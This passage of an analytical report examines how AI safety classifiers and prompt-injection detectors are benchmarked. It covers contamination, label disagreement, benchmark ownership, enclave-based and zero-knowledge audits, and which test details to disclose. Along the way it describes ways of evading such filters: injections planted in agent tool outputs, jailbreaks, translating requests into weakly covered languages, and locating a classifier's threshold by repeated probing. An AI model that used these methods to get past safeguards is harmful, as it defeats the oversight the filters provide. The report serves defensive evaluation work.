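| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

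(The last column gives ranges because the paper doesn't show how each classifier did on the ten harmless new prompts. The calculation uses the paper's breakdown by category, since its list of sources adds up to 100 prompts too many.)

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall is about the same on both sets, so the difference in the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop. The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, because its recall fell from about 90% to about a third.

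The gap between a classifier's scores on the two sets is a poor way to rank products, because a classifier that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Young recommends judging classifiers primarily by how well they generalise, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and classified just 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly.

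Some of Qwen3Guard's misses may not be mistakes. Young's printed examples of adversarial prompts include a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A printed example of a borderline prompt is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and the results imply that at least nine of the ten borderline prompts were labelled harmful. The annotators agreed closely (0.89, where 1 is complete agreement), but they applied the study's idea of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, and a plea for a refund doesn't clearly fit any of them.

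The new prompts are probably harder, too. Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and none of the nine classifiers in the comparison caught more than about 55% of the harmful ones. The classifiers as a group also got 57% of the jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 wrong, although these had been online for years. If contamination were widespread, they should have done better. This doesn't rule out contamination for Qwen3Guard, which did well on the public prompts.

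The scoring may also have affected Qwen3Guard's result. The classifier can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", but Young's description of how the software read its answers mentions only "safe" and "unsafe". Business requests with a possible bad motive are the kind of prompt a classifier might label "controversial".

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* runs a leave-one-dataset-out test on about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, after merging two of the original 18. Its main classifier is a probe on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B. The paper trains the probe on 16 datasets, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each dataset in turn. It then summarises all the scores with a single AUROC.

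The probe has an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out data from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which uses a dataset excluded from training. It ranks a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order about once in 330 pairs in the first test and about once in 11 in the second. Across four chat models, the leave-one-dataset-out test lowered AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

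The effect on false alarms can be much larger. The Enron dataset consists entirely of harmless business emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them after training on other Enron emails, but 17.4% when its training data included none. By contrast, its accuracy on a mixed dataset called SafeGuard fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

The probe had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Enron prompts look like emails and are all harmless. Mosscap prompts are all malicious attempts to extract a password, and they all come with the same instructions to keep it secret. A second classifier named a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, so the datasets were easy to recognise.

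*When Benchmarks Lie* looks for such cues with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. Of the 50 most influential features in a classifier built on them, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out. Other cut-offs give anything from 7 to 28. But deleting all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 point because other features made up for them, so the paper doesn't claim that these cues cause the gap. None of the seven standard remedies it tested closed the gap.

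The stricter test can be too harsh. Leaving out a dataset may remove the only examples of some kind of attack, whereas a real developer would train on everything available. Each dataset is also scored by a different probe, and the best threshold varied widely between probes. Pooling those scores can lower AUROC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. In other ways the test is too easy, because some of the datasets resemble one another and nobody is trying to fool the probe. The 8 points also come from probes trained for the paper, so they aren't an estimate for any product on the market.

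Copied attacks can't have inflated the 0.912 score, because a search found no malicious prompt in more than one dataset. That leaves a mixture of distribution shift and label disagreement. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, and the scores alone can't show whether HarmBench was harder because of its wording or its definition of harm.

### Detectors inside an AI agent

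Liu's comparison of prompt-injection detectors avoids most disputes about labels. AgentDojo includes the tool calls that solve each of its tasks. Liu ran those calls without a language model to get outputs with no attacks, then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. Any output that changed counted as injected. The main comparison has 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

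At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard's recall falls from 95.1% on BIPIA to 2.1% on AgentDojo. Training on BIPIA's attack texts explains very little of this drop. PIGuard's training data contained many attack texts from one half of BIPIA, but the 95.1% covers only the other half, and a search of the training data found none of that half's attack texts. Recall on both halves together is 97.9%. The rest of PIGuard's success on BIPIA probably comes from training on the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers. Some of this is also contamination, because 31% of BIPIA's clean emails were in the training data.

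At its default threshold, PIGuard catches about 74% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. It gives a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password has changed. To cut false positives to 1%, an operator would have to raise the threshold so far that nearly every attack would get through.

A low false positive rate on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a low one inside an agent. The table shows the share of harmless items that five detectors flagged at their default thresholds, and the share of AgentDojo tasks that at least one false alarm would stop.

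| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A customer who tested ProtectAI v2 on emails and web pages would see almost no false alarms, but the classifier would stop more than two thirds of attack-free AgentDojo tasks. False positives on the two agent tests, however, were fairly well correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.67, so testing on one agent's outputs probably helps predict false positives on another's.

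Some of PIGuard's false positives on AgentDojo came from the format of the outputs. When Liu removed the field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. But at a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

A 1% false positive rate on 585 outputs means five or six false alarms, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Liu also chose the threshold on the same outputs used for scoring, which favours the detectors. Both agent tests are simulations, and Liu decided where to plant the attacks in τ-bench. Choices like these could easily explain a 10-point difference between two detectors, but not a fall as large as PIGuard's.

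### The same answers under another policy

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provides the clearest evidence on label disagreement. An operator can run the classifier in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as harmful, or a loose mode, which counts them as harmless. The report gives F1 for both modes on seven English test sets. Some of the 8B model's results follow, with averages calculated from all seven sets.

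| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Both columns use the same model and prompts, so contamination and distribution shift cannot explain the differences between them. ToxicChat and OpenAI's set label more borderline prompts as safe than Aegis does, and that alone can change F1 by 15 points.

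The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 90.0, which uses the better of the classifier's two modes for each test set, according to a note under the table. A product would normally run in one mode, and either one averages about 86. A rival classifier, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0 in the same table, so Qwen3Guard ranks first only if it can switch modes between test sets.

Disagreement over labels seems to be common. *Protect* (2025) used a large model to relabel data from public safety datasets, and its developers checked samples of the changes. In one group of 48,218 examples, the new labels differed from the originals 20.9% of the time. Some of those changes are probably the model's errors, but if half are right, a perfect classifier would get only about 90% accuracy on the original labels.

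### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* reports an even larger fall for ProtectAI v2, from a perfect F1 on 50 synthetic examples to 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts. The paper cites this as further evidence of memorisation and concludes that the detector can't generalise to attacks that appeared after its release.

The two sets test different tasks. The 50 synthetic examples contain prompt injections and jailbreaks as well as harmless prompts. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 kinds of misuse, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The harmful requests are direct, such as asking for a phishing email, and contain no attempt to override a model's instructions.

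Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the detector as a tool for finding prompt injections and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". By that definition, a plain request for a phishing email isn't an injection, so letting it through is correct. A buyer who had read the card should therefore expect a recall of zero on JBB-Behaviors.

The dates don't support the memorisation explanation either. *JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced JBB-Behaviors, took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from another collection, AdvBench, and 27 from a second one. AdvBench dates from 2023, the year before ProtectAI v2. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, ProtectAI v2 caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, whether old or new.

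The 0.000 also can't be the best F1 over all thresholds, although *GuardNet* presents it that way. With a low enough threshold, any classifier can flag everything, which on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 must therefore come from a single threshold, so it isn't comparable with the 0.714 that the paper's own classifier gets at its best threshold. That 0.714 is only a little better than the score for flagging everything.

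ProtectAI v2 generalises poorly, and Liu's test shows this more clearly than Protect AI's own results. Protect AI reports an F1 of 99.9% on its evaluation data and 95.5% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't used in training, which is a modest drop. Liu found that, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught only 0.5% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Those attacks are prompt injections, which Protect AI built the detector to catch.

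### Telling the causes apart

Label disagreement is usually the easiest cause to check. Reviewers who haven't seen the classifier's answers relabel the new prompts under the classifier's own policy, and the tester recalculates the score. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a version of this check for a related task, deciding whether a chat model had refused a request. Two of the researchers labelled every response and settled their 227 disagreements before comparing their labels with any classifier's. WildGuard matched these labels 88.0% of the time and Qwen3Guard 89.6%.

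On one set of disguised requests, only 58% of the responses that WildGuard labeled as failures to refuse were correctly labeled. The researchers found that WildGuard's definition of a refusal matched theirs, so the other 42% were real errors.

To measure contamination, a tester needs new examples made in the same way as the public ones and labelled by the same rules. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal questions in Thai, cites a public arithmetic test that was copied in this way, with the copy kept private. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private copy. The public and hidden parts of *NitiBench+* itself are so alike that 13 models' scores on them differ by at most 0.16 points, so a much higher score on the public part would suggest contamination.

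Comparing a classifier's scores on prompts from before and after its training takes less work but is less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a developer may have had private access to material before its public release. Newer prompts may also be harder.

To test for distribution shift, the tester can keep the attack the same and change its surroundings, or keep the content and change the format, as Liu did by removing field names. It also helps to include a model that can't have seen the test. Liu prompted Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, to act as a detector. It caught 55.3% of the attacks, so a model can do at least that well without having seen AgentDojo. To measure the shift that matters to an operator directly, the tester has to use the operator's own traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) does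 this for six new threats, with production data that none of the tested classifiers had seen.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the tests relate to each other. The classifier catches 91% of the harmful prompts in a public test and 34% (46 of 135) of those in a new test. Reviewers then find that the classifier's policy allows 60 of the 135 new prompts, all of which the classifier had let through.

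| Test | Recall | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 91% | |
| New prompts made like the public ones | 85% | 6 points, contamination |
| New kind of prompt, if harmful under the classifier's policy | 61% (46 of 75) | 24 points, distribution shift |
| New kind of prompt, with the tester's labels | 34% (46 of 135) | 27 points, label disagreement |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might blame contamination for all 57 points, when it accounts for 6.

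Nobody has published such a breakdown for Qwen3Guard's actual drop on Young's prompts. Outsiders can't easily produce one, because Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse and printed only a few examples from each category.

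## Do hidden test sets and outside benchmarks solve the problem?

Hidden test sets solve part of the problem because developers can't train on items they have never seen, which rules out the easiest way to inflate a score. But readers can't see the items either, so they have to trust the owner about the labels, the range of harms covered and whether the set happens to favour one product. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş needed access to the individual records to discover that a request for vehicle-hijacking software was labelled "harmless".

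With an outside benchmark, the developer doesn't choose the test. But the benchmark's owner may have its own interests, depending on who funds it and whose products it ranks.

### Who owns the test

Lakera, which sells the detector Lakera Guard, runs a private test called PINT. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The comparison by Artificial Analysis uses public test sets. Researchers who sell no classifiers developed two more benchmarks: BELLS, presented in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), and its successor, presented in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026).

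| Benchmark | Owner of the test | Who pays | Who can see the items | Who is ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINT | Lakera | Lakera | Lakera, and people whose requests it approves | Lakera Guard and rivals |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons and company sponsors | Official items: MLCommons. Practice items: a tenth public, the rest on request | Chat systems from large developers and from sponsors that opt in |
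| Artificial Analysis | The academic groups behind three public sets | A partnership with NVIDIA, on undisclosed terms | Everyone | NVIDIA's classifiers and rivals |
| BELLS and BELLS-O | Researchers, mainly at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre | For BELLS-O, partly a grant from the UK AI Security Institute | BELLS: a sample is public, the rest on request. BELLS-O: people who get access to the download | Other organisations' products |

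### Lakera's private test

PINT has 3,007 English inputs. Some are attacks, and others are chat messages, public documents or "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that look like attacks. Lakera keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them. It publishes the code for running the test and invites other vendors to ask for a score.

Lakera promises that it will never "directly" train Lakera Guard on any of the test inputs. This promise is narrow because some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database, which includes entries from players of Gandalf, its prompt-injection game. Lakera could keep its word and still train on thousands of other entries in the same database, and it would be surprising if it didn't. Lakera Guard would then have an advantage on those attacks over most rivals, which don't have the database. An outsider can't measure this advantage without seeing both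 the test and the training data.

### AILuminate's rules

AILuminate tests whole chat systems, including any filters around the model, so its grades don't show how much a classifier contributes. It is still useful here because MLCommons has described the benchmark's defences against gaming in unusual detail.

The benchmark has 12,000 hidden official prompts and 12,000 practice prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Ghosh and colleagues report that they adopted a licence that bans training on the practice prompts. A tenth of those prompts are public under a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with attribution, so the ban presumably covers only the rest. Ghosh and colleagues did not have developers sign agreements against such training, strictly limit the number of evaluations, or search the internet for leaked prompts.

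MLCommons's penalties are stricter than its checks. It can permanently ban a developer that breaks the rules, even by accident, but it relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers to detect violations. One rule requires any system a company advertises with a grade to have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the tested one, which would have prohibited what Meta did with Llama 4.

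Another rule forbids developers from studying the benchmark's topics and teaching a system to refuse questions about them. This rule is needed because a grade depends only on the share of responses that violate the benchmark's policy. A system that refused every request would therefore earn the top grade, "Excellent", which requires fewer than 0.1% violations.

MLCommons also hides the evaluator, a group of models that jointly decide whether each response is a violation. A company that had the evaluator could use it to filter its system's responses and get a perfect score, even if the system wasn't perfectly safe. Ghosh and colleagues believe the evaluator's mistakes, which readers can't examine, are the largest source of error. A system's margin of error can span several grades.

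MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, including those from the practice tests. The rule stops a company from advertising its best practice-test result. Read literally, it also stops a critic from publishing a practice-test result that casts doubt on an official grade.

### Public items and published instructions

Artificial Analysis instead used public test sets and published the instructions it gave to every classifier, so anyone can dispute a label or rerun the comparison.

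This openness lets readers judge whether the comparison is fair. For example, Artificial Analysis gave Google's ShieldGemma a policy that covers more than the four categories Google advertises, so some of its misses may be on harms it wasn't built to detect. The comparison also includes at least four NVIDIA classifiers, several in more than one mode, which gives NVIDIA more chances to score high by luck.

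However, publishing the instructions does not reduce contamination. NVIDIA's role as partner is less worrying than it would be for a hidden test, because a rival that suspects favouritism can repeat the work.

### BELLS: general models ahead

For BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues compared five specialised products with six general chat models, such as GPT-4, that they simply asked to label each prompt as harmful or benign. The test has 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. They keep the full set private, partly to prevent gaming. The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to recall on plain harmful prompts, a quarter to recall on jailbreaks and half to avoiding false positives:

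BELLS score = ¼ × recall (plain) + ¼ × recall (jailbreaks) + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Type | Recall, plain | Recall, jailbreaks | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
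| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The original table has the two recall headings the other way round. The paper's breakdown by category shows that this is a mistake: Lakera Guard's average over the eleven categories of plain harmful prompts is exactly 66.5%.)

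Every general model scored higher than every specialised product, but the gap between the lowest general score and the highest specialised score was only 0.005, far less than the margin of error. NeMo's classification as a specialised product is also doubtful, since it consists of GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard scored near zero, but both products look mainly for jailbreaks and injections. Mariaccia and colleagues tested them on plain requests because a real filter has to handle both. The scores are a good reason for a buyer not to rely on either product alone, but they aren't evidence that the products do their own job badly. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to moderate content, is a fairer comparison. It caught about 63% of the plain harmful prompts, while every general model caught at least 75%.

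A company that sells no classifier has no motive to favour one, but its test can still do so by accident. In the test by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 did the first round of labelling for the dataset and then ranked first. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may still have had some advantage, even though human reviewers checked the borderline and harmful items.

### BELLS-O: a more mixed result

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including several strong content classifiers that BELLS did not cover. The specialised systems no longer trailed the general models on content moderation. Qwen3Guard-8B in its strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The difference in recall is not statistically significant. The typical specialised system was about five times as fast.

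The cost comparison is less clear. Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems in their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference and wrote that specialised systems were about ten times cheaper. They dropped this claim in the revised paper and concluded that cost depends more on how the operator runs the model. When they processed one prompt at a time, Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b at $0.064. When they processed prompts in batches, Qwen3Guard's cost fell to $0.004, a sixteenth of gpt-oss-120b's. A busy platform would pay something like the batch cost, while a small one might pay the one-at-a-time cost.

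The general models did better on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. All the specialised jailbreak detectors flagged more than 25% of such requests on average. The comparison depends partly on labelling, because Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question inside a jailbreak template as harmless. An operator that wants to block anyone who uses such templates would regard many of those flags as correct.

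Specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked these models to look for harmful content, not injections, which put them at a disadvantage. The test also used two public datasets, and PIGuard has previously done much better on public data than on AgentDojo.

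These results contradict BELLS less than they seem to. Mariaccia, who worked on both, warned with colleagues in 2025 that the BELLS findings applied only to the products they tested. BELLS-O also restricts its content-moderation prompts to clear cases, which helps explain why Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% here but only about a third of Young's disguised requests. BELLS-O used only 300 harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard's true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, most flags would be false alarms where harm is rare.

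### How a new test can favour one model

In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the company Mistral came first by a wide margin, with about 97% recall. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because they had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the prompts. They concluded that the small model was detecting a "fingerprint", a pattern in the text typical of Mistral's models.

They had another model rephrase the 380 synthetic prompts and reran the test. The Mistral model's recall across all 1,100 harmful prompts fell 3 points to about 94%, which means it missed roughly 33 more of the 380. No other system's score changed much. If the owner of a hidden test made the same mistake and didn't notice, outsiders would have little chance of finding it.

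To check for any remaining trace of where the prompts came from, Waibl and colleagues calculated each system's recall separately for each prompt source. The results also offer new evidence on how far public scores overstate performance. All 24 systems caught a larger share of the 420 harmful prompts taken from existing datasets than of the 300 the researchers wrote by hand, with a median gap of about 11 points. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 97.9% and 91.0%, respectively. Contamination could explain part of the gap, but so could harder wording or a different mix of topics. For example, the researchers wrote no prompts about harm to minors, for ethical reasons.

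Waibl and colleagues have put their datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where users need approval to download them. Other researchers can now check the labels, but a developer that gets access can also train on the items, and copies may spread. Even if the approval process slows this down, a score of 95% on BELLS-O will probably mean less in two years than it does now.

### Refreshing the items and limiting submissions

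Replacing items is the simplest way to keep a test useful. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve, occasionally adds some to the official set, and compares each system's results on old and new prompts. If a system does much better on the old ones, its developer may have seen them.

The comparison has limited power. If a classifier catches 90% of 1,000 old prompts and is then tested on 500 new ones, only a gap of more than about 3 points would be distinguishable from chance. A larger gap doesn't prove cheating, because the new prompts may be harder. Even without a gap, the classifier may work poorly on real traffic, since the old and new prompts can leave out the same kinds of cases. Refreshing the test set also makes scores from different years harder to compare. MLCommons requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

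Limiting submissions reduces how much a developer can learn from its scores, which is also the aim of the Ladder. AILuminate has no strict limit. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run unlimited offline tests with open-source guard models and can also take an online practice test that uses the private evaluator.

Limiting submissions doesn't keep the hidden prompts secret. When a tester sends them to a model over the internet, they pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could record them all in a single run. Developers usually promise not to keep the prompts, but a low submission count doesn't show that they kept that promise.

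### Fixing a hidden test in advance

The owner of a hidden test could also change it after seeing the results. Suppose the owner's product catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and a rival's catches 920. If the owner deletes 50 attacks that only the rival's product caught, its product's recall rises to 94.7% and the rival's falls to 91.6%.

A cryptographic hash can expose this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The procedure is short:

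1. The owner puts the items, labels and scoring code into one file and adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess against the hash.
2. The owner publishes the file's hash before testing any product.
3. After the test, the owner gives the file to an auditor or releases it.
4. The recipient calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

A matching hash proves that the file is the one the owner committed to, but not that the labels are right or that nobody leaked the items. The owner could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal only the most favourable one, so there should be a public record of every hash and the test it belongs to. The hash is no evidence of what the file contains if nobody ever gets to see it.

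### Testing inside secure hardware

A hash of the test also doesn't show which model produced a score. The tester needs evidence about the model to establish that, but developers are reluctant to hand over their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives companies a strong reason to keep the weights secret.

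Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *Attestable Audits*. They use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The test works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software, and its chip signs a statement identifying that software. This signed statement is called an attestation.
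2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test items and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The chip signs a second statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the test items. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
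5. When users later send prompts to a model running in an enclave, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and refuses to run if it doesn't. Each reply comes with a signed statement that users can check against the log.

The last step addresses the risk that a company submits one version and sells another. For a safety classifier, the hashed files would have to include the threshold and the policy as well as the weights.

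Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model about the same size as many safety classifiers. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Their enclave couldn't use graphics chips. They expect newer hardware that supports them to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost.

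Google has since tried double-blind evaluation on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the results in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail. The evaluation group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then did the same with its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute used only a public model and public data, so neither side had a secret to protect.

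The attestation proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, if the hardware is secure. Researchers have found attacks on enclaves, and everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware. In Google's pilot, the enclave also ran in Google's own cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the model and the test, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

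Secure hardware also can't detect a bad test. If the labels are wrong, the chip will sign the wrong score. Nobody outside the auditor's team can see the items, so a signed score from a poor test could be more misleading than an unsigned one because it looks more official.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove something about a secret model without revealing the model or relying on a chip maker. One method, ZEN, proves that a neural network reaches a claimed accuracy on a test set, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). In outline, such a proof has four steps:

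1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much like a hash.
2. Software translates the model's calculations and the scoring into a very large set of simple arithmetic operations.
3. The developer runs the model on the test set and generates a proof that the committed model got the claimed score.
4. Anyone with the commitment and the test set can check the proof without seeing the weights.

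These proofs take far more computing than an ordinary test. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. But it has been applied to models large enough to be useful. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits a system called zkLLM with the first proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, more than most of the classifiers in BELLS-O's top group have.

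The proof hides the model from readers, but the developer still sees the test items because it has to run the model on them. Publishing its commitment before it receives the items prevents it from changing the model to suit them. If it receives the items first, it can train on them and then produce a valid proof of an inflated score. Either way, the developer has seen the items, so the next version of the classifier needs a new test.

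A proof of a score also doesn't show what the model saw in training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a model came from a stated training process and a committed collection of data. In principle, a developer could combine such a proof with a check that the collection contains no test items. That would rule out exact copies, but the check could still miss paraphrases and translations, as ordinary contamination searches do.

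## Who should see which details?

Keeping the test items secret protects a test, but a score that nobody can check is weak evidence. Some of the material that would let outsiders check the score would also help attackers get past the classifier. A developer therefore has to decide who sees each detail: everyone, customers and vetted researchers, or only regulators and auditors. The choice should depend on how much work the detail would save an attacker and what an honest reader could do with it.

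### The case for openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have since applied the idea to much more than ciphers, because a defence that depends on attackers not knowing how it works fails once somebody finds out. Attackers do find the weaknesses of classifiers. In Anthropic's public demonstration, they found a universal jailbreak within a week.

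The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, though. An army that loses a key can switch to a new one, and a good cipher has no other known weakness. A classifier with 95% recall misses one in twenty harmful messages, and its developer may have to retrain it to fix just some of those misses. Kerckhoffs' principle is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for long, but it doesn't show that publishing every miss is harmless.

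Outsiders also find faults that developers overlook or don't mention. Liu found test inputs in PIGuard's training data, which was possible only because that data was available to search. A regulator may not have enough staff for this work. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for AI models warned that the responsible office had excellent staff but too few of them, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

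Finally, buyers need published results to compare products. California's legislature gave a similar reason in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models. It found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". This is a strong argument for publishing error rates, which buyers need, but a weak one for publishing the text of a jailbreak, which few buyers would know how to use.

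### The case for restriction

An attacker can probe a classifier repeatedly, and some details of its test results reduce the number of attempts needed to get past it. This matters most on services that ban accounts after a few flagged messages, because each failed attempt brings the attacker closer to a ban.

Closing a gap also takes time, because the developer may have to collect examples, retrain the classifier and check that false positives haven't risen. If the details come out before the fix is ready, attackers can use them immediately, while most customers can only add human review or switch off a feature.

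Some test data is illegal to hold, so OpenAI couldn't have published the images behind its child-safety results or sent them to ordinary researchers. This justifies restricting the images, but not the error rates calculated from them, which OpenAI published.

In SB 53, the legislature praised transparency but kept reports of serious incidents out of public records because they could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

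The main problem with restricting access to details is that the company deciding what to withhold is often the one that publication would embarrass. Its claim that a detail is dangerous is therefore credible only if it can explain how an attacker would use that detail.

### Error rates and breakdowns

An attacker learns very little from overall recall. Someone who reads that a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts knows that about one in ten gets through, but not which ones. Published scores could help an attacker pick the weakest product, but the attacker could also find it by sending the same prompts to each product. The false positive rate is even less useful to attackers. Both figures should be public, because if only customers could see them, buyers couldn't compare products before signing a contract.

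Results for each kind of harm are nearly as safe to publish, because most attackers have a fixed goal. Someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from learning that the filter is weaker on fraud. A high miss rate for weapons might encourage that person, but it doesn't provide a working prompt. Platforms can use the results to adjust their moderation where the filter is weak.

Results by language or type of disguise are riskier to publish because an attacker can change these without changing the goal. When Tehabsim and colleagues published that a detector caught only 3.4% of attacks translated into Zulu, they also told attackers what to try. Still, this saves attackers only a modest amount of effort. If a classifier is weak in just one of 20 languages, an attacker who tries them in random order will fail nine or ten times on average before finding it. On a service that bans an account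 after three flagged messages, publication saves the attacker about three accounts. Operators with Zulu-speaking users need the figure, so a developer could give it to customers immediately and to the public after a short delay that allows time for a fix.

Very narrow categories need more care. A miss rate for one precisely described way of wording requests about explosives is almost an instruction for getting past the classifier, whereas a miss rate for all requests about explosives is much less useful for that purpose.

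### Thresholds and test items

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier and knows that its threshold is 0.8 can reword a request until it scores below 0.8, then send it to the real product once. The threshold is more useful to this attacker than a miss rate, because it shows when the rewording is good enough. It is useless to someone who can't see the classifier's scores.

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help for long, however. The attacker could send the product a request with a known score of 0.5, see whether it passes, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven requests would locate the threshold to within 0.01. Operators gain more by hiding scores from users.

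The public loses little if the threshold stays private, as long as the developer publishes the error rates at that threshold. Customers who run the classifier themselves need the threshold to set it up, and auditors need it to check that the deployed configuration is the one the developer tested.

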